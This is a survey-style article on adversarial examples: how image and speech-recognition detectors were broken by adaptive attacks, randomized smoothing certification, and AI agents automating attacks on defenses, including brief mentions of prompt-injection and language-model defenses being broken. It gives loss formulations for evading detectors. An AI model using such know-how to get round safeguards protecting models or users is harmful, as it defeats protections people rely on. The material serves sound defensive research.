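The detector takes its measurements by counting steps, which hides the gradient, as many defenses did at the time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defenses that were from the same conference and claimed to be secure against white-box attacks. They found that seven relied on hidden or unhelpful gradients. Nobody seems to have published a direct attack on the 2018 detector, so its robustness remains untested.

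It was also slow, taking around 70 seconds per image to measure 1,000 directions in the slowest experiment. Ordinary images take longest because the search has to go further before it reaches a boundary, and they make up most of what a real system would process.

### A related detector, defeated in 2020

Researchers tested later detectors against attackers who did adapt. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann had proposed a detector that measures how a network's scores respond to noise. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, evaded it by making the scores of adversarial examples resemble those of ordinary images. They then trained a new detector on these examples, but an attacker who adapted to it cut its detection rate to 1.7%, with 5% of ordinary images flagged. Repeating the attack and retraining didn't produce a detector that could withstand adaptive attacks.

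*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) sets two requirements that are meant to be hard for an attacker to meet together. The network's probabilities must change little when the defender adds random noise to the image, which rules out minimal-distortion examples. A gradient attack on the image must also succeed within a few steps, as it does on ordinary images, which have a decision boundary close by in some direction. An attack that moves an image deep into the wrong class to withstand noise, as OptMargin does, should fail the second requirement.

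Unlike the 2018 team, Yu and colleagues attacked their own detector. The attack's loss had four terms, one for fooling the classifier and three for passing the detector's checks. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value, the detector caught at least 49% of adversarial examples while flagging 20% of ordinary images. When they adjusted it to flag only 10% of ordinary images, the worst-case detection rate fell to 26%. The detector could miss most attacks at either setting, but feature squeezing had caught almost none in a similar test.

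Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could balance four terms at once, and used a much simpler attack. They first made a high-confidence adversarial example x′, then looked along the straight line between it and the original x:

x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

If a point on the line withstood noise but lay too far from a boundary, they moved toward the original. If it was close to a boundary but sensitive to noise, they moved back toward x′. When a point failed both checks, they started again with a new x′. The attack lowered the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the examples.

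The two requirements were therefore compatible. Tramèr and colleagues also found that the length of the defense's gradient steps varied greatly with the network's confidence, so the number of steps was a poor measure of distance. They thought standard steps would probably have made the detector more effective.

### From a vote to a proven radius

Voting over noisy copies later worked better as a method of certification. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) mention region classification as a similar method without guarantees. Randomized smoothing replaces the cube with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Earlier researchers had proved that the result of such a vote stays the same within some distance of the input. Cohen and colleagues found the largest distance that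 can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

Suppose the network gives the leading class to a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up to a share p_B. No change to the image with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64.

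The proof bounds how far a change δ to the image can lower the leading class's vote share. With two classes, the worst possible network has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Moving the image by δ then lowers the leading class's share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For any other network with the same original vote share, the leading class keeps at least this share after the change.

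The formula also helps explain why the 2017 vote failed. On CIFAR-10, the noise in its cube had a standard deviation of about 0.012 per color value. Even if the network gave every copy the same label, 100,000 samples of Gaussian noise at that level could certify a radius of only about 0.05, and OptMargin moved the images by about 0.25. Cohen and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.0 on ImageNet and trained the network on noisy images so that it could still classify them.

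This reduces accuracy, which region classification had avoided. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, and 49% were both classified correctly and certified to a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 2.0, the best certified accuracy was 19%. Even 0.5 is a modest distance in a large photograph, since a change of that size spread evenly over 224 by 224 pixels shifts each color value by only a third of one brightness level.

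Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Their procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large, and it abstains when the vote is too close. A certificate shows only that the answer stays the same within the radius, and that answer may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures an attack's strength by the radius within which the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to make the same mistake.

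*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification, because it scales to large networks of any design. Most of its computation still goes into sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network near the image, and reports higher certified accuracy and nearly ten times faster certification. *LipNeXt* (2026) instead limits how fast a network's output can change with its input. The resulting guarantee does not depend on chance, and the method now extends to models with a billion parameters.

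Researchers have also extended smoothing to rotations, poisoned training data and reinforcement learning. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to a language model that detects intrusions in network traffic. In every test, the share of inputs that survived an actual attack exceeded the certified share, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the large gap to a cautious bound based on only 200 samples. But the attacks came from a substitute model, and the survival rate leaves out inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Using a stronger attack or calculating both shares over the same inputs could narrow the gap.

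## Detecting altered speech: a 2019 defense and its defeat in 2020

Speech recognizers turn recordings into text, so an attacker can aim for a whole sentence instead of a single wrong label. A person hears the original speech with a little noise, while the recognizer outputs the attacker's phrase, such as a command to a voice assistant. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether defenses that clean up images would also work on sound, then proposed a detector based on audio's order in time, a property still images lack.

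The strongest attack they used was the audio version of the optimization attack, which Carlini and Wagner had published in 2018. A digital recording is a list of numbers, here 16,000 per second, so a typical four-second clip gives the attacker about 64,000 values to adjust. The attack looks for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · loss(x + δ, t)

where x is the original recording and t is the target phrase. The loss is high when the recognizer gives that phrase a low probability. The recognizer was DeepSpeech, which processes a recording both forward and backward, so the text it produces for one moment can depend on sounds before and after it.

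### Defenses borrowed from images

Yang and colleagues tried four ways of cleaning a recording before transcribing it. Quantization rounds every value to the nearest multiple of a number q, and smoothing applies a median or average filter. Both are audio versions of the methods in feature squeezing. Downsampling halves the number of values per second and then reconstructs the missing ones. The fourth method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, which should remove the attacker's noise.

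The results against a static attacker were mixed. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the attack raised the word error rate to 103%, measured against what the speaker had said. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.) Rounding to multiples of 256 lowered it to 29%. On Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of short recordings, rounding lowered the error rate only from 96% to 71%, and raised the rate on ordinary recordings from 27.5% to 42.9%. The autoencoder barely helped on LibriSpeech, with an error rate of 99% on adversarial recordings and 30% on ordinary ones.

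An adaptive attacker needs to modify the search only slightly. To beat quantization, the attacker makes every change a multiple of q, which rounding can't remove. For downsampling, the attacker targets the values that remain, and for median smoothing, the attacker passes the gradient back to whichever value was the median. The team tested these attacks on 50 recordings from each dataset. They beat downsampling on 92% of the LibriSpeech recordings and 90% of the Common Voice ones, quantization on 98% and 100%, and median smoothing on 98% and 96%.

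The defenses did make the attacks louder. Without a defense, the noise peaked at about 1.6% of the recording's peak. Median smoothing and downsampling raised this to between 7% and 9%, and quantization raised it to 28% on LibriSpeech and 34% on Common Voice. Yang and colleagues write that listeners can ignore the extra noise from quantization, but both figures exceed the limit of about 18% implied by the range they call tolerable.

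### The temporal dependency check

The attack optimizes δ for the recording as a whole, and nothing in the search makes it work on only part of the recording. The proposed detector tests for this in three steps:

1. Cut the recording at a fraction k of its length, such as one half, and transcribe only the beginning.
2. Transcribe the whole recording and keep the start of that transcript, up to the length of the text from step 1.
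3. Compute the error rate between the two texts, and flag the recording if it exceeds a threshold.

In the paper's example, DeepSpeech transcribes an ordinary recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and the first half alone as "then good bye said the raps", where one word in six differs. After an attack, it transcribes the full recording as "hey google" but the first half as "he is", where both words differ. Cutting a recording removes context that DeepSpeech uses, but in ordinary speech the sound of each word still carries most of the information.

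With the cut at one half, the check had an AUC of 0.930 on LibriSpeech and 0.936 on Common Voice, so a random adversarial recording had about a 93% chance of having a higher error rate than a random ordinary one. A small recurrent network that the team trained to tell the two kinds of recording apart had AUCs of only 0.645 and 0.712. The check was also simpler than the 2018 image detector because it needed no adversarial examples for training. It does need recordings long enough to cut, so the team left out a dataset of one-second commands.

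### The inventors' own attacks

Yang and colleagues also attacked their own detector. The comparison between two texts has no usable gradient, so they tried three ways around it.

The segment attack, which changes only the part of the recording before the cut, succeeded 2% of the time. In one failure, the target was "this is an adversarial example", but the recognizer produced "this is an adversarial losin ver", because the unchanged end of the recording still contained the words "lost in reverie".

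The concatenation attack, which alters the two parts separately and then joins them, failed altogether. Two parts that produced the transcripts "this is an" and "adversarial example" on their own produced "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift" when joined, which is mostly the original sentence. Both failures are weak evidence for the defense, because an attacker has to control the transcripts of both the whole recording and its beginning, and neither attack optimized the two together.

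The combination attack does exactly that, by minimizing

‖δ‖² + c · (loss(x + δ, t) + loss(beginning of x + δ, beginning of t))

When the attacker and the defender both cut at one half, the AUC fell to 0.607 with word errors and 0.518 with character errors, close to chance. The AUC was 0.957 when the defender cut at two thirds instead. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed cutting at a random point between 20% and 80% of the recording. An attacker can respond by adding a loss term for each of several cut points.

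| Attacker's cut points | Defender cuts at 1/2 | Defender cuts at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.873 |

*AUC of the check against the combination attack, using word errors.*

They concluded that the random version "appears to be robust in all cases". Their summary gives the AUC of 0.873 from the last row, but four of the five attackers with fixed cut points did better. Each cut point the attacker added reduced the random version's AUC, until it was no better than a fixed cut at one half.

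### The 2020 re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues included the check in their 2020 study because it was the only non-image defense they had seen at the main machine-learning conferences. Carlini, one of those colleagues, had helped develop the original audio attack and had co-written the 2017 paper on ensembles with Song.

They were confident that something was wrong with the evaluation, because the attacks often failed even with no limit on distortion. An attack without a limit should always succeed eventually, because the attacker could replace the whole recording with a person speaking the target phrase, which should pass the check like any other ordinary speech. The high AUCs therefore suggested that the search for attacks was faulty.

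The 2020 team thought Yang and colleagues' combination attack looked almost exactly right. They first suspected the single weight c, which gives both loss terms the same importance, but their own attack worked without a second weight. They also suspected the code that the combination attack was built on, which is hard to debug. That code starts with a loose limit on the size of the change, tightens the limit by 10% after each success and then searches again. The team couldn't confirm what had gone wrong because Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code.

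Their own version minimizes, within such a limit,

loss(x′, t) + loss(x′_pre, t_pre)

where x′ is the altered recording and x′_pre is its beginning. The text t_pre is the start of the target phrase, cut to the number of characters that the recognizer currently produces for x′_pre. If the first half currently gives "he is", which is five characters with the space, and the target is "hey google", the search pushes the first half toward "hey g".

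The attack uses the target phrase in both loss terms, so it pushes the first half toward the start of that phrase. The detector compares the first half with the start of the current full transcript, but early in the search that transcript can still be far from the target phrase. Using it in the loss would make the two terms conflict, with one pulling toward the target and the other toward the wrong text.

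To beat the random version, they attacked cut points at 25%, 50% and 75% at once, which also worked for cuts in between. They tightened the limit on distortion only after the recognizer produced the exact target phrase and the beginnings matched perfectly. The attack reached the target phrase and fooled the detector every time. The median distortion, measured as the largest change to any single value, was 46 on a 16-bit scale of 65,536 steps, only about 12% more than the 41 needed without the defense.

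Two other teams also evaded the check in 2020. Liu and Ditzler, in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, added a term to the loss that makes DeepSpeech rely more on the sound at each moment and less on its context, which made the altered recordings much harder to detect. Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, kept the noise proportional to the original sound at every moment. With this method, a recording altered to be transcribed as "transfer to bob ten dollars" gave "transfer to bob" when only its first half was transcribed.

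### Thirteen defenses with the same problem

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 defenses in their study, including the ensembles and the noise-based image detector described earlier. By "circumvented" they mean that a better attack lowered a defense's performance well below the published figure, though not always to zero. One defense averages a network's predictions over blends of the input image with other images. Its inventors had reported about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive attack. The new attack reduced this to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same adversarially trained network reached without the defense.

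Nearly all 13 papers had included adaptive attacks. According to the study, the share of defense papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But the attacks were often weak, because researchers reused one built for an older defense or chose loss functions that were hard to optimize. The 2020 team's attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. Twelve of the 13 teams replied and confirmed the results.

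The team had picked defenses that illustrated different ideas, so 13 out of 13 is not an estimate of how often published defenses fail. They also argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Surviving an existing attack is therefore only a sanity check, even if that attack was adaptive against the defense it first targeted.

### Audio detection in 2025 and 2026

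The temporal dependency check still works fairly well against attackers who ignore it. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) measured AUCs of 0.81 to 0.96 for the check on twelve newer speech models, though it failed completely on recordings of one or two words. Their own detector also tests for inconsistency, by transcribing the recording at three levels of numerical precision and comparing the results. An attacker who optimized for all three levels produced every target phrase and cut the PVP detector's AUC to about 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

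*DistriBlock* (2023) introduced a detector based on how the recognizer spreads probability over possible pieces of text. The paper reported that adaptive attacks were either still detectable or very noisy. Pizarro and colleagues, two of whom had worked on DistriBlock, later reduced the detector's AUC to about 0.69 with fairly little noise.

Combining the two detectors forced the attacker to add far more noise, a much larger effect than in the 2017 ensembles. In the most demanding version, the attack still evaded detection, but the noise was nearly as strong as the speech, and slightly stronger on one model. A longer search might find examples with less noise, because the adaptive search ran for only 1,000 steps per recording, compared with 4,000 for the static attacks in the same paper.

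Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, report a detector for images, text and audio that catches over 97% of adversarial examples while rejecting 1% of ordinary inputs. They say it also withstands strong adaptive attacks, but they designed those attacks themselves, as Yang and colleagues had done. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a detector for language models that take audio as input. It caught only 69% of altered recordings once the attacker knew about it.

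### Can AI agents do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own attack. They noted that AutoAttack had only partly succeeded against two defenses they broke completely, and that it can't directly test many detectors.

Carlini and Tramèr later helped test whether AI agents could do this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code for 75 image defenses, 51 from real research projects and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. The agent had to alter 1,000 images within a set limit, and it broke a defense if accuracy fell below half its original level. Together, the agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defenses. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones.

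An earlier version of the study looked at where the agents got stuck. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defenses running in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Much of the difficulty therefore came from messy research code. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the 37% probably understates what agents can do now.

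Agents have since improved on the attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised attacks on language models, mostly by recombining known ideas, that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. The paper proposes such automated searches as the minimum standard for testing a defense. This weakens the 2020 argument, which applies better to a fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack than to an agent that can write a new attack for each defense. But an agent's failure to break a defense still isn't strong evidence that the defense works. Some of the defenses in the 2025 benchmark already had published attacks, and giving the agents the attack papers didn't help much.

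Better automation would also be useful for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that most defenses for these models are no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks, and it fully or substantially breaks 12 well-known ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates adaptive tests of defenses that protect AI agents from instructions hidden in outside data. Some of the ten defenses it tested still protected agents, especially those that rely on the design of the whole system.
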